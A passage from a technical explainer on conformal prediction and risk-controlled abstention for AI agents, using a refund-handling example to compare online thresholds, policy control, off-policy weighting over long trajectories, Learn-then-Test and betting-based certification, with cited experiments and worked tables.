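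Regret here is the total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Lee and colleagues prove that ExAUL's regret grows as √(T log H) for H thresholds, the same rate as with full feedback. A standard method that learns only about the threshold it drew has an extra factor of √H in its regret, or about 32 for 1,000 thresholds. They also prove that low regret limits selective risk, so the number of wrong answers beyond the allowed share α grows no faster than √T, even if the questions shift or an opponent chooses them in response to the agent's past behaviour.

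The theorem's constants are large, though. With 30,000 questions, half of them answered, it guarantees with 95% probability that selective risk exceeds its target by at most 14 percentage points. For a 10% target, that allows an error rate of 24%, and with 1,000 questions the allowed rate rises to 92%. The bound also applies only to a number of questions fixed in advance, so it isn't an anytime guarantee.

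### Tests on shifting questions

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B on streams that changed from TriviaQA to the harder Natural Questions. After the change, selective risk rose sharply with the standard method but stayed under control with ExAUL. A second experiment varied the share of hard questions among 60,000 questions, with a target of 10%. "Mixed" means that both kinds arrived together, and "in blocks" means that all the TriviaQA questions came first.

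| Stream and model | 20% hard | 40% hard | 60% hard | 80% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Mixed, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| In blocks, GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| In blocks, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The selective risk was above the target in seven of the eight streams with mostly hard questions. These results don't contradict the theorem, which allows a larger excess. In every mix, 16–21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5–7% for TriviaQA, a difference that the averages don't show. ExAUL met its target mainly when there were enough easy questions to offset the hard ones. It uses one threshold for all questions, so it can limit errors on the hard ones only to the extent that they get lower confidence scores.

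In another test, a language model played a user who saw ExAUL's past decisions and chose questions to make it fail. At first this user asked only hard questions, but ExAUL responded by abstaining more. The user then mixed questions on which the agent was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident, and selective risk stayed below its 20% target. In simulated conversations about text passages, selective risk was about 11% after 15,000 questions against a target of 10%, compared with 19% without abstention. When Lee and colleagues replaced the confidence score with random noise half the time, selective risk still moved towards its target, but more slowly and with more abstentions.

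In the question-answering tests, a small language model gave each answer a thumbs up or down by comparing it with the correct one. It agreed with human judges on 92% of about 4,300 answers. The 8% disagreement is almost as large as the 10% error target, so the error rate human judges would find could differ noticeably from the figures in the table.

The refund shop faces a larger version of this problem. A customer who wrongly receives a full refund will give a thumbs up, and one who is correctly refused will probably give a thumbs down. ExAUL would learn to act when customers are likely to be pleased. The shop should use staff verdicts as feedback instead. ExAUL is also designed to receive feedback on every answer, so if staff check only a random sample, the shop has to weight each verdict by the inverse of that answer's chance of being checked, as Wang and Simeone do.

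## When the agent's own actions cause the shift

Online methods adjust only after misses occur. When the shop changes the agent, it could act sooner, because it can know how likely the old and new agents each are to take a given action. It could use these probabilities to reweight the log before the new agent handles any requests. But the shop has usually used the log to develop the new agent, so the calibration cases and the new cases may no longer be independent.

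### One round of feedback

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies this dependence in protein design. An engineer measures how brightly some proteins glow, fits a model to the measurements, and uses the model to choose a new protein that should glow more brightly. Different measurements would have led to a different choice. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift, meaning that the next inputs depend on the data already collected, while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same.

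Ordinary weights account for only part of this dependence. Suppose the refund agent checked half of the logged claims by photograph and half by courier report, and will now check 80% of claims with whichever method had more successes in the log. Photographs lead by 8 successes to 7, so the ordinary weight of a photograph case is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. But if one of those 8 successes were swapped with a new case that was a courier success, courier reports would lead by 8 to 7. The agent would then use photographs only 20% of the time, so the right weight for that photograph case is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

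Fannjiang and colleagues therefore compute each case's weight from the data set in which that case and the new one have traded places. This restores the coverage guarantee for any prediction model, but it can mean refitting the model for every case and every possible answer. With 96 measured proteins, one new protein and the 111 brightness values they tried, that would mean fitting 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For ridge regression, a simple linear model, 97 fits are enough.

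To compute the weights, the engineer has to know how the old proteins were chosen and how the design procedure would choose new ones given any other data set. In protein design, the engineer often controls both.

A separate calibration set avoids most of this work. If the shop trains the new agent on one part of the log and calibrates on the rest, the calibration cases don't influence the agent. The problem is then ordinary covariate shift, so the weighted quantile from earlier applies. The dependence returns if the shop adds the agent's new cases to the calibration set and updates the agent again, or if it uses the calibration set to choose between agents.

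### Many rounds

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to any number of rounds. The method pools the new case with the old ones and weights each case by the probability that it came last. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that end with that case, divided by the total for all orders.

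Suppose the agent starts by requesting a photograph or a courier report with equal probability. After a successful photograph, it requests another photograph 90% of the time. After a courier report, it is again equally likely to request either. If the first two cases are one successful photograph and one courier report, the order photograph, courier has a relative probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the reverse order has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that the photograph came last is therefore 0.25/0.30, or 83%.

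The chance that a photograph settles a claim multiplies the probability of each order by the same amount, so it cancels. If the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed, the shop needs only the agent's choice probabilities, including those the agent would have had if the same cases had arrived in a different order.

In principle this works for any joint distribution with a probability density, exchangeable or not. But the shop would generally have to know the whole distribution and sum over every order of the cases, and 100 cases have about 10^158 orders. Feedback covariate shift is easier because the first n cases are independent and their order doesn't matter. Even so, with 32 initial cases and five rounds, the exact weights take about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by using only the last few rounds. Using two rounds reduces the count to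 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

In protein design experiments with 32 initial measurements, the one-round method lost coverage from the second to the fourth round, while the approximation stayed above its target through all five. In active learning, where a model repeatedly picks which cases to have labelled, the approximation kept its coverage over 70 queries. Ordinary conformal prediction, the one-round method and ACI all lost coverage, though ACI's guarantee is for the long run and means little over 70 queries.

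The cost was occasional prediction intervals of infinite width when a neural network chose proteins too far from its data.

### Why picking the agent breaks the guarantee

These methods describe the uncertainty of an agent already chosen, but a shop would more likely use them to choose one. It might train 20 versions of the refund agent, estimate each one's error rate on the calibration set, and release the boldest version that appears to stay under 10%.

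This selection favours versions whose errors the calibration set understates. A version with a true error rate of 15% has about a 10% chance of making 10 errors or fewer on 100 cases. If all 20 versions were that bad and their estimates were independent, at least one would pass 88% of the time. The estimates aren't independent, because they use the same cases, but the bias remains. Reweighting doesn't remove it, because reweighting is valid only if the version was chosen without using the calibration outcomes.

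*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of policy in the calibration. A policy is the agent's rule for how likely it is to take each action. The method starts from a trusted policy whose true risk is already at or below the tolerated level α. A single number, β, sets how far the new policy may depart from the trusted one.

1. Run the trusted policy and record its actions and which of them were errors. Split the records into a training part and a calibration part.
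2. Train the new policy on the training part. Any training method will do.
3. For a given β, take the smaller of two numbers for each action: its probability under the new policy, and β times its probability under the trusted one. Rescale the results to sum to 1. This is the capped policy.
4. Weight each calibration case by its action's probability under the capped policy divided by that under the trusted one. Add a stand-in for the next case, with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, and compute the weighted error rate.
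5. Start with a very small β and raise it until the weighted error rate exceeds α. Keep the last value that passed.
6. Deploy the capped policy by rejection sampling: draw an action from the new policy, accept it with a probability that enforces the cap, and draw again if it is rejected.

Suppose each agent chooses actions with the same probabilities for every request. The trusted agent chooses a full refund, partial refund, store credit or refusal with probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and the new agent with probabilities of 0.72, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04. In 200 calibration decisions, the trusted agent was wrong on 12 of 60 full refunds, 3 of 60 partial refunds and 1 of 40 store credits.

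| β | Full | Partial | Credit | Refusal | Weighted error rate | Draws accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8.5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 9.9% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 12.8% | 58% |
| 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 16.4% | 100% |

The smallest β reproduces the trusted agent, and the largest reproduces the new one. With α = 10%, the search stops at β = 1.0 and keeps β = 0.5. When the new agent proposes a full refund, the shop accepts it with probability 0.5 × 0.30/0.72 = 21%. The shop needs 2.4 draws per decision on average. It can change α later by repeating only the search, without retraining the new agent.

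The search starts at the cautious end because the error rate may not rise steadily with β. It could exceed 10%, dip below it by chance, and rise again, and a search for the largest β that passes would then select a value from that dip.

### How strong the guarantee is

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced. The ε term is the price of choosing the policy on the same data. If β hardly depends on any single case, the choice can't exploit chance much. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%.

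In the example, one more wrong full refund would push the error rate at β = 0.5 over 10%, and β would drop to 0.2, a relative change of 150%. A finer grid of β values would make such jumps smaller. The cap also helps, because doubling β never changes the probability of any action by more than a factor of two. A small change in β therefore causes only a small change in behaviour, which isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary tuning setting.

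The proof requires exact weights, but after several rounds these again depend on every possible order of the past cases. In practice, Prinster and colleagues therefore treat the past data as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. They also estimate the stand-in's weight from a sample of proposed actions, and that sample could miss a rare action with a larger ratio.

### Tests on short tasks

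The first of the three main experiments tests a related method that sets a threshold instead of a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and the method removed claims with confidence below the threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share can rise as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if one of four claims is false and two true ones are removed, the share rises from one in four to one in two. Older methods therefore need a more cautious version of the loss. Over 25 random splits, the new method kept the average share at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%, and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the labels may not be accurate enough to support the lowest targets.

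The second experiment tests policy control in active learning on three data sets: robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and use of medical care. The learner started with 48 records and chose 10 more, one at a time, favoring those with the most uncertain predictions. Prinster and colleagues added an artificial constraint that unusual records were more likely to violate. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, and in some cases the error ended lower than without control. Only about 10 of the first 48 records were used for calibration, so the stand-in case alone took up nearly half of the 20% allowance at the start.

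In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, and an artificial function that imitates protein design scored them. Further training without control soon made more than 80% of the model's proposals infeasible. Policy control kept that rate down. When the target rate was above 60%, the controlled model also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Such a high rate is tolerable in this experiment because an infeasible proposal wastes only one trial, but a refund agent that was wrong 60% of the time would be useless.

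A supplementary test ran a standard optimizer, which learns the constraint as it goes, with and without policy control. At all three sampling temperatures, the optimizer alone violated the constraint more often than the 40% target. Adding policy control kept the violation rate well below the target.

None of these experiments involves an agent that uses tools over a long task. Each one filters a single answer or picks one record or sequence at a time.

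### Why long tasks are harder

A trajectory's weight is its probability under the new agent divided by its probability under the old one. The probabilities of the customer's replies and the tools' outputs cancel if the customer and tools respond to the same actions in the same way, which leaves the product of the ratios of the two agents' action probabilities at each step. If the new agent is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take the action at each of 50 steps, the trajectory's weight is 1.1^50, or about 117.

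This reduces the log's effective sample size. Under the old agent, the ratio at each step averages exactly 1. Suppose the ratios are independent across steps and each has a mean square of 1.05, so that it typically differs from 1 by about 22%. The mean square of their product over T steps is then 1.05^T, and n logged trajectories have an effective sample size of about n/1.05^T.

| Steps | Weight if every ratio is 1.1 | What 1,000 trajectories are worth |
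|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 952 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 377 |
| 50 | 117 | 87 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 8 |

With 50 steps, the shop could learn as much from 87 requests handled by the new agent, with staff checking each decision, as from the log. With 100 steps, the log is equivalent to fewer than nine such requests, and a 10% error rate requires at least nine.

The table may be optimistic for language models, because one step can contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own ratio. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, show that if the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the variance of their product over t tokens is e^(tσ²) − 1. With σ² = 0.001, a typical token ratio differs from 1 by only about 3%, but over 10,000 tokens the product's mean square is e^10, or about 22,000. A thousand trajectories would then have an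 effective sample size of less than one. When Cai and colleagues trained a model on reasoning problems, the ratios of single tokens stayed fairly stable, but the product drifted away from 1 at later positions. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) reports extremely large and small ratios in agents that work over several turns, even when each turn has a single ratio.

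Statisticians ran into this problem long before language-model agents existed. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that even a lower-variance form of reweighting can need on the order of 2^H trajectories of H steps to reduce its error by a constant factor. For 20 steps, that is about a million trajectories. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named the problem and proposed comparing how often the two policies visit each state, instead of multiplying ratios across steps. This helps when many trajectories pass through the same states, as in a warehouse where stock levels recur. But for a language model, as Cai and colleagues point out, the state is the entire text so far, so the ratio for a state is itself the product of all the earlier ratios. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning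 with Structures* (2025) notes that when there are very many states, no method avoids exponential growth in general without further assumptions.

Cai and colleagues avoid extreme weights by replacing the product of the ratios with their geometric mean, which is 1.1 for fifty ratios of 1.1. This stabilizes training, but the geometric mean is not the correct weight, so it can't restore a coverage guarantee.

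Another option is to weight by outcome. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, build conformal intervals for the total reward a new policy will earn, using trajectories from an old one. Their weight compares how likely the two policies are to earn a given total from a given start, averaging over all the trajectories that produce that total. They tested this on stock control, where totals vary widely. But if the only outcomes are success and failure, the weight for a success is the new agent's success rate divided by the old one's, so computing it requires the very rate the shop is trying to find out. Errors in estimated weights lower the guaranteed coverage, as they do under ordinary covariate shift.

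Capping the ratio for the whole trajectory would keep the weights small but leave little room for improvement. A trajectory whose ratio is 10 after 50 steps has an average step ratio of only 1.047. Rejection sampling is also harder to apply to a whole trajectory. The shop can reject a single proposed refund before anyone sees it, but rejecting a trajectory would mean discarding messages that the customer has already answered, unless the shop can rehearse the task in a simulator first.

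### What the shop has to know

Conformal Policy Control assumes a stationary environment. Customers may respond differently to different actions, but their responses to the same action and the mix of requests must stay the same over time. If customers learn which wording gets a refund, the shop can't rely on old outcomes, even if it knows every action probability exactly. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, September 2026) found that exposure to other agents' answers can also break coverage, which fell from 90% to 74% when those agents unanimously gave a wrong answer.

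The shop also needs the probability of each action under both the old and new policies, so it has to keep the old model running or record its probabilities while it is in use. If a vendor withholds these probabilities, the shop can only estimate the ratios, and the guarantee no longer holds exactly. When actions are free text, two differently worded messages may be the same action. Comparing exact wordings then makes the policies look further apart than they are, and adding up the probabilities of all equivalent wordings is rarely feasible.

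Finally, the trusted policy must have some chance of taking any action the new one will take. If the old agent never asked for photographs, the log contains no evidence about what happens when an agent does. The cap handles this safely but bluntly. Because β times zero is zero, the capped agent never asks for a photograph, however large β is. Likewise, an agent with a new tool would never use it. To allow this, the shop has to gather some outcomes first, for instance by having the trusted agent use the tool on a small random share of requests while staff approve each decision. The trusted policy's error rate must stay below α even with the risk this adds.

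## Setting an abstention threshold that holds under shift

The refund agent can pass any request to staff, and the usual rule is that it should do so when its confidence in its finished decision falls below a threshold. (Stopping partway through a task is a separate problem.) A shift can make that threshold too low, even if the agent still ranks its decisions well, because decisions with the same confidence are now wrong more often.

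### Weighing errors against staff time

The best rule is for the agent to answer when the expected cost of an error is below the cost of abstaining. C. K. Chow worked this out in papers from 1957 and 1970, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025). If a wrong decision costs L, a staff review costs A, and the decision is correct with probability c, the agent should answer when (1 − c)L < A, or c > 1 − A/L. If a wrong refund decision costs $30 and a review costs $3, the threshold is 0.9.

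Suppose 100 requests fall into three groups, and a shift lowers the agent's accuracy without changing its stated confidence.

| Requests | Stated confidence | Accuracy before and after | Expected cost if the agent decides, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.97 | 97%, 95% | $0.90, $1.50 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 92%, 80% | $2.40, $6.00 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 80%, 60% | $6.00, $12.00 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the agent decides the first 70 requests and staff decide the rest. Before the shift this costs $198, compared with $300 for sending everything to staff. After the shift it costs $330, so the shop would spend less without the agent. If the shop also sent the middle group to staff, the total would be $240.

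Miscalibration changes the decision only when the stated and true probabilities are on opposite sides of the threshold. After the shift, 0.97 is too high for the first group, but the agent is still right to answer. Underconfidence can also cost money. If the agent states 0.85 for decisions that are right 95% of the time, the shop pays $3 for a review to avoid an expected loss of $1.50. The shop should therefore check calibration near 0.9 first, since the average ECE can be low even when the error there is large.

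Many operators set an error limit rather than a penalty for each error. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes their problem as choosing a threshold that meets the limit while answering as many inputs as possible. A limit on selective risk restricts only the average error across answered requests, whereas Chow's rule applies to each request individually. In the example, the agent's 70 decisions had a selective risk of 5.1% before the shift and 11.4% after it.

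### Why single-option prediction sets are not enough

Letting the agent act whenever its prediction set contains one decision doesn't limit selective risk, because the sets that miss the correct decision can be mostly single-decision sets. The worst-case selective risk depends on how often the agent acts.

Let ε be the share of all sets that miss the correct decision, P₀ the share of sets that are empty, and P₁ the share with one decision. Every empty set is a miss, so at most ε − P₀ of the misses can come from single-decision sets. Their error rate is therefore at most

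(ε − P₀) / P₁.

With ε = 10% and 2% of sets empty, this is 10% if the agent acts on 80% of requests, 16% if it acts on half of them, and 40% if it acts on a fifth. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove that the formula is exact when there are two possible answers, because a set with both always contains the correct one. They also found that earlier papers had used incorrect versions of the formula. With four possible decisions, sets of two or three can also miss the correct one, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

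The shop can compute this limit without labels, but it has to know the miss rate ε, which a shift changes. If the miss rate has doubled to 20%, the limit for an agent that acts on half of its requests is 36% instead of 16%. Allowing more misses also doesn't always raise the answer rate, because the sets shrink and eventually become empty. In one of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' tests, no value of ε gave single-answer sets for more than about 40% of cases.

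### Why the best-looking threshold can fail

If the shop instead chose the lowest confidence threshold that kept errors under 10% in its log, that threshold could look safe just because the last few decisions it let through happened to be right. This can happen because selective risk doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls, just as removing more medical claims could raise the share of false ones among those left.

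Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct a case in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* where an existing method exceeds its error limit this way, even with independent data and no shift. The method adds one imaginary error before comparing the error rate with the limit, but this doesn't prevent the failure. Suppose the agent's confidence is useless, with 12% of its decisions wrong at every confidence level. A threshold that lets the agent answer ten logged requests passes if all ten answers are correct, which happens 28% of the time. Whatever threshold the method then picks, 12% of the agent's new decisions will be wrong.

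### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that each threshold is unsafe, and the shop uses a threshold only if it can reject that hypothesis using the data. Testing many thresholds separately would bring back the problem of choosing among 20 versions of the agent, because at least one unsafe threshold is likely to pass by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ, the allowed chance of a false pass, by the number of thresholds. This keeps the overall chance of a false pass within δ but makes every test harder to pass. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction.

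1. Split the labelled requests in half. Use the first half to build the confidence score and list some thresholds, from strict to permissive.
2. In the second half, take the requests the agent would answer at the first threshold and count its errors.
3. Compute an upper bound on the selective risk with 90% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which so few errors would have only a 10% chance.
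4. If the bound is at most 10%, go on to the next threshold. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, send everything to staff.

| Threshold | Requests answered | Errors | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 6.3% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 110 | 5 | 8.3% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 150 | 11 | 10.9% | Stop |
| 0.80 | 190 | 12 | 9.2% | Not tested |

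The shop deploys 0.90. It can't use 0.80, even though that threshold would have passed, because the guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. The procedure can deploy an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test. The chance of that is at most 10%, no matter how many unsafe thresholds come after it.

With no errors among n answered requests, the bound is 1 − 0.1^(1/n), so the method needs at least 22 answered requests for a 10% limit and 45 for a 5% limit. One error raises the requirement for a 10% limit to 38, and two raise it to 52. If the first threshold on the list is so strict that the agent answers only 15 requests, the bound is 14% even with no errors, so the 10% test fails at once and the agent never acts. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points that share δ, which protects against one bad start but makes each test stricter.

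Another repair, from Wang and colleagues, starts from a threshold already known to be safe and limits how far the data can relax it. Suppose that at the safe threshold the agent answers 50% of requests and gets 4% of those answers wrong. If the limit is 10% of answers, the margin is 0.50 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.03. With 999 calibration requests, the method may then include at most 33 more of them, so the answer rate can rise to about 53%. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so a particular set can still produce a threshold that is too low. In tests on three sets of questions, the method increased the answer rate but was very conservative when the margin was small.

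### Certifying one threshold for several conditions

All these guarantees assume that new requests come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. To protect against changes it expects, the shop can certify a separate threshold for each condition.

Suppose that at a certain threshold the agent answers 70% of clothing requests, and 4% of those answers are wrong. It answers 50% of electronics requests, and 20% of those answers are wrong. When electronics makes up 20% of requests, the selective risk is 6.4%, so a pooled test with enough data would pass the threshold. When electronics grows to 60% of requests, the risk rises to 12.3%.

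Instead, the shop can run Learn-then-Test separately on clothing and electronics, using the same list of thresholds, and deploy the stricter of the two resulting thresholds. Each test goes from strict to permissive, so that threshold has passed both. The selective risk of any mix is a weighted average of the two groups' risks, so it stays within the limit however the mix changes. Both tests have to be right, so each should use δ = 5% to keep 90% confidence overall. Each group then needs at least 29 answered requests, instead of 22, even if none contain errors. The guarantee doesn't cover a new product or a new refund policy.

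### Tests under unfamiliar conditions

Saeed and colleagues tested certified thresholds on the shifted question sets described earlier. They ran 27 tests for each of the two Qwen models, trying three separately trained versions of the model on each of nine shifted sets. They certified the thresholds with Learn-then-Test, using the baseline tasks and two others, science questions and emotion labels, that stood in for a shift.

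They compared two confidence scores, the model's highest option probability and a learned risk score. The risk score is a logistic regression that also uses the gap between the two most likely options, how widely the probability is spread, and the number of options. They also tried conformal sets, where the model answers when one option remains in the set. The table shows the results for a 10% limit, with the 0.6-billion-parameter model first.

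| Rule | Answer rate | Average selective risk | Tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned risk score | 38% / 56% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Highest probability | 43% / 56% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Single-option conformal sets | 54% / 74% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |
| Learned score, stricter of two thresholds | 35% / 52% | 5.2% / 3.6% | 3 / 2 |

The learned score did better than the highest probability even though the two ranked errors about equally well within each test set. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with different numbers of options. A probability of 0.6 may mean something different with two options than with 77. On the larger model, the two scores had almost the same answer rate, so abstaining more often can't explain the learned score's advantage there.

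The counts are only descriptive because the three versions of each model faced the same questions. The average risks are also understated, because a set on which the rule answers nothing counts as 0%. In streams simulated from one version of each model, the models answered no banking or financial items when using the learned score. On exam questions, the larger model answered 67% and got 16% of those wrong, its only error rate above 10% in that simulation. Exam questions resemble the baseline tasks, so the model stays confident on them even when it is wrong.

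A count of zero violations of a 5% error limit can be misleading, because a model that never answers can't break the limit. When Saeed and colleagues certified the learned score on the baseline tasks alone, the small model answered none of the shifted inputs and the other model answered 1.4%. They had only 400 labelled cases for certification, and the models answered 60 to 350 of them at the candidate thresholds, so a threshold could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2–3%. With a fuller version of the score, four of six runs had no threshold that passed. In a fifth run, the strictest threshold failed and ended the test, although later ones would have passed.

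Saeed and colleagues also measured how far each input lay from familiar data and gave unfamiliar inputs a separate threshold, intended to be stricter, but this changed little. With the learned score, the counts at a 10% limit stayed at 4 and 6 with or without the separate threshold, because it was rarely stricter than the ordinary one. Distance barely predicted errors (AUROC 0.54 and 0.50), since some unfamiliar inputs were easy and some familiar-looking ones were hard. Adding distance to a version of the risk score that also used other signals worsened the results on both models.

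Applying the stricter threshold to every input (last row of the table) gave the fewest results over the limit. Saeed and colleagues found this only after looking at the data, and they note that it still needs to be confirmed on other shifts.

### Betting on each threshold

Rerunning Learn-then-Test every day gives an unsafe threshold a new chance to pass each time. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) introduces a method, CSA, that removes this problem. They designed it for settings where a model keeps training after deployment and an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong.

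For each threshold, CSA keeps an imaginary sum of money, starting at 1, and bets that the threshold is safe. For an error limit α and a bet of size λ, each answer the threshold would release multiplies the sum by

- 1 + λα if the answer is correct
- 1 − λ(1 − α) if it is wrong.

With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, these factors are 1.05 and 0.55. If exactly 10% of answers are wrong, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the bet is fair. If more are wrong, the sum shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, a starting sum of 1 has at most a 1-in-K chance of ever reaching K in a game that is fair or worse. A large sum is therefore evidence that the threshold is safe, no matter when the shop checks the sum.

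For the refund agent, the method would work as follows.

1. List 15 thresholds and give each a sum of 1.
2. Let the agent draft a decision for each request. Release it if its confidence reaches the deployed threshold, and otherwise send the request to staff.
3. Check the draft even if staff took over. Update the sum of every threshold that would have released it.
4. When a sum reaches 300, certify that threshold. With 15 thresholds and δ = 0.1, this leaves at most a 5% chance of ever certifying one while it is still unsafe.
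5. Deploy the most permissive certified threshold. Until there is one, release nothing.

With λ = 0.5, a threshold would pass after 157 decisions with three errors. CSA sets λ before each outcome, based on the results so far. With a larger bet λ, the sum grows more after a correct answer but shrinks more after an error. In the extreme case, λ = 1/(1 − α), one error reduces the sum to zero, and 22 correct answers in a row raise it above 10. The same calculation gives the 22 requests in Learn-then-Test.

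A threshold takes much longer to certify when its true error rate is close to the limit. Even with the best bet, reaching 300 takes about 225 decisions if the true error rate is 4%, but about 2,400 if it is 8%. Khosravi and Huo prove that the expected time grows with the inverse square of the margin below the limit, and that no method can improve on this rate. A confidence score that better separates right from wrong decisions therefore helps more than tuning the bets.

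### The bound and its assumptions

The theorem limits the observed error rate among released decisions. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, at every moment,

error rate ≤ α + ν + c₁√(ℓ/N) + c₂ℓ/N,

where N is the number of decisions released so far, ℓ = log(1/δ) + log log(eN + e), and c₁ and c₂ are constants that the paper doesn't specify. The drift term ν is the average allowance for drift that the operator declared. With δ = 0.1, the probability is 80%.

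The bound is loose early on. If c₁ were 1, the square-root term alone would add about 20 percentage points after 100 released decisions and 2 points after 10,000. The error rate could therefore be well above a 10% limit in the first week without violating the bound.

The bound also assumes that errors become more common as the threshold is relaxed, so that every threshold stricter than a safe one is safe too. It assumes that the agent and its score stay fixed from when the agent drafts a decision until the checker marks it. The bound counts only the errors that the checker marks, so if the checker marks a third of all wrong decisions as correct, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 15%.

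The most important assumption here is that drift won't make a certified threshold unsafe. Ville's inequality doesn't require exchangeability, but a certificate shows only that a threshold was safe at some point, and in the basic version of CSA, certificates are permanent. If the return window shrinks after the refund agent's threshold is certified, the agent keeps using that threshold while its errors rise.

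A second version cancels all certificates at preset times and starts again, which takes about 100 to 400 requests each time. The shop still has to declare in advance an upper limit on drift within each period, and the bound fails if the real drift is larger. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead bounds selective risk within a window of requests, using labels from a random sample of them.

### Tests of Conformal Selective Acting

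Khosravi and Huo replayed recorded answers to eight sets of medical, legal, financial, science and mathematics questions, with limits from 5% to 30%. CSA stayed within the limit in all 480 runs. The paper highlights one limit for each set. At those limits, CSA answered between 29% and 72% of the questions, Learn-then-Test answered none on three sets, and adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit in every run.

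The test was easier than a real deployment in two ways. It counted errors as a breach only after 500 released answers, although in the paper's motivating example, a hospital, an early cluster of errors already breaks a contract. Each run also repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so it contained no real drift.

In a second experiment, the models kept training between rounds of 100 questions. Khosravi and Huo reported no breaches in 100 runs over five tasks, with answer rates above 50%. They extended the recorded answers by shuffling them, which probably removed some of the drift. On the mathematics task, they counted a breach only if the error rate exceeded the limit plus the theorem's extra terms. CSA's running error rate on that task reached 58% in one run, against a limit of 40%. On a set of medical exam questions with a 30% limit, answering everything would have given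 28.5% errors, so staying within the limit required little abstention.

The hardest test used 16 adversarial arrangements of the questions, such as easy ones first and hard ones later. CSA never broke the limit, but it released no answers in nine arrangements. Conformal risk control, an older method with a fixed threshold, also released no answers in nine and broke the limit in four, so CSA was safer without withholding every answer more often.

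The checker is the main obstacle for the refund shop, because a person has to decide whether a refund was right. CSA can work with only a random sample of checks by giving each one more weight. Khosravi and Huo tested this on mathematics problems with a 40% limit and 20 runs per row.

| Share checked | Rounds until first certificate | Answer rate | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 93% | 1 |
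| 50% | 138 | 86% | 3 |
| 20% | 312 | 71% | 6 |
| 10% | 705 | 47% | 6 |

The delay grew about as fast as the theory predicts. The theorem gives the same bound for all four rows, but breaches rose from one run in 20 to six in 20. The bound's extra terms may still allow for these breaches, but an operator with a strict 40% limit would count them as failures. An operator that can check only a tenth of its decisions should therefore set the limit below the error rate it can tolerate.

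### When no threshold works

A threshold works only if confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones well. It can't help on the banking and financial sets, where 30–60% of even the small model's most confident answers were wrong, as noted earlier. With a 30% error rate, the chance of 22 correct answers in a row is about 1 in 2,500, so Learn-then-Test would almost never certify a 10% limit there. Abstaining on every decision is then the correct result, though it leaves none of them automated.

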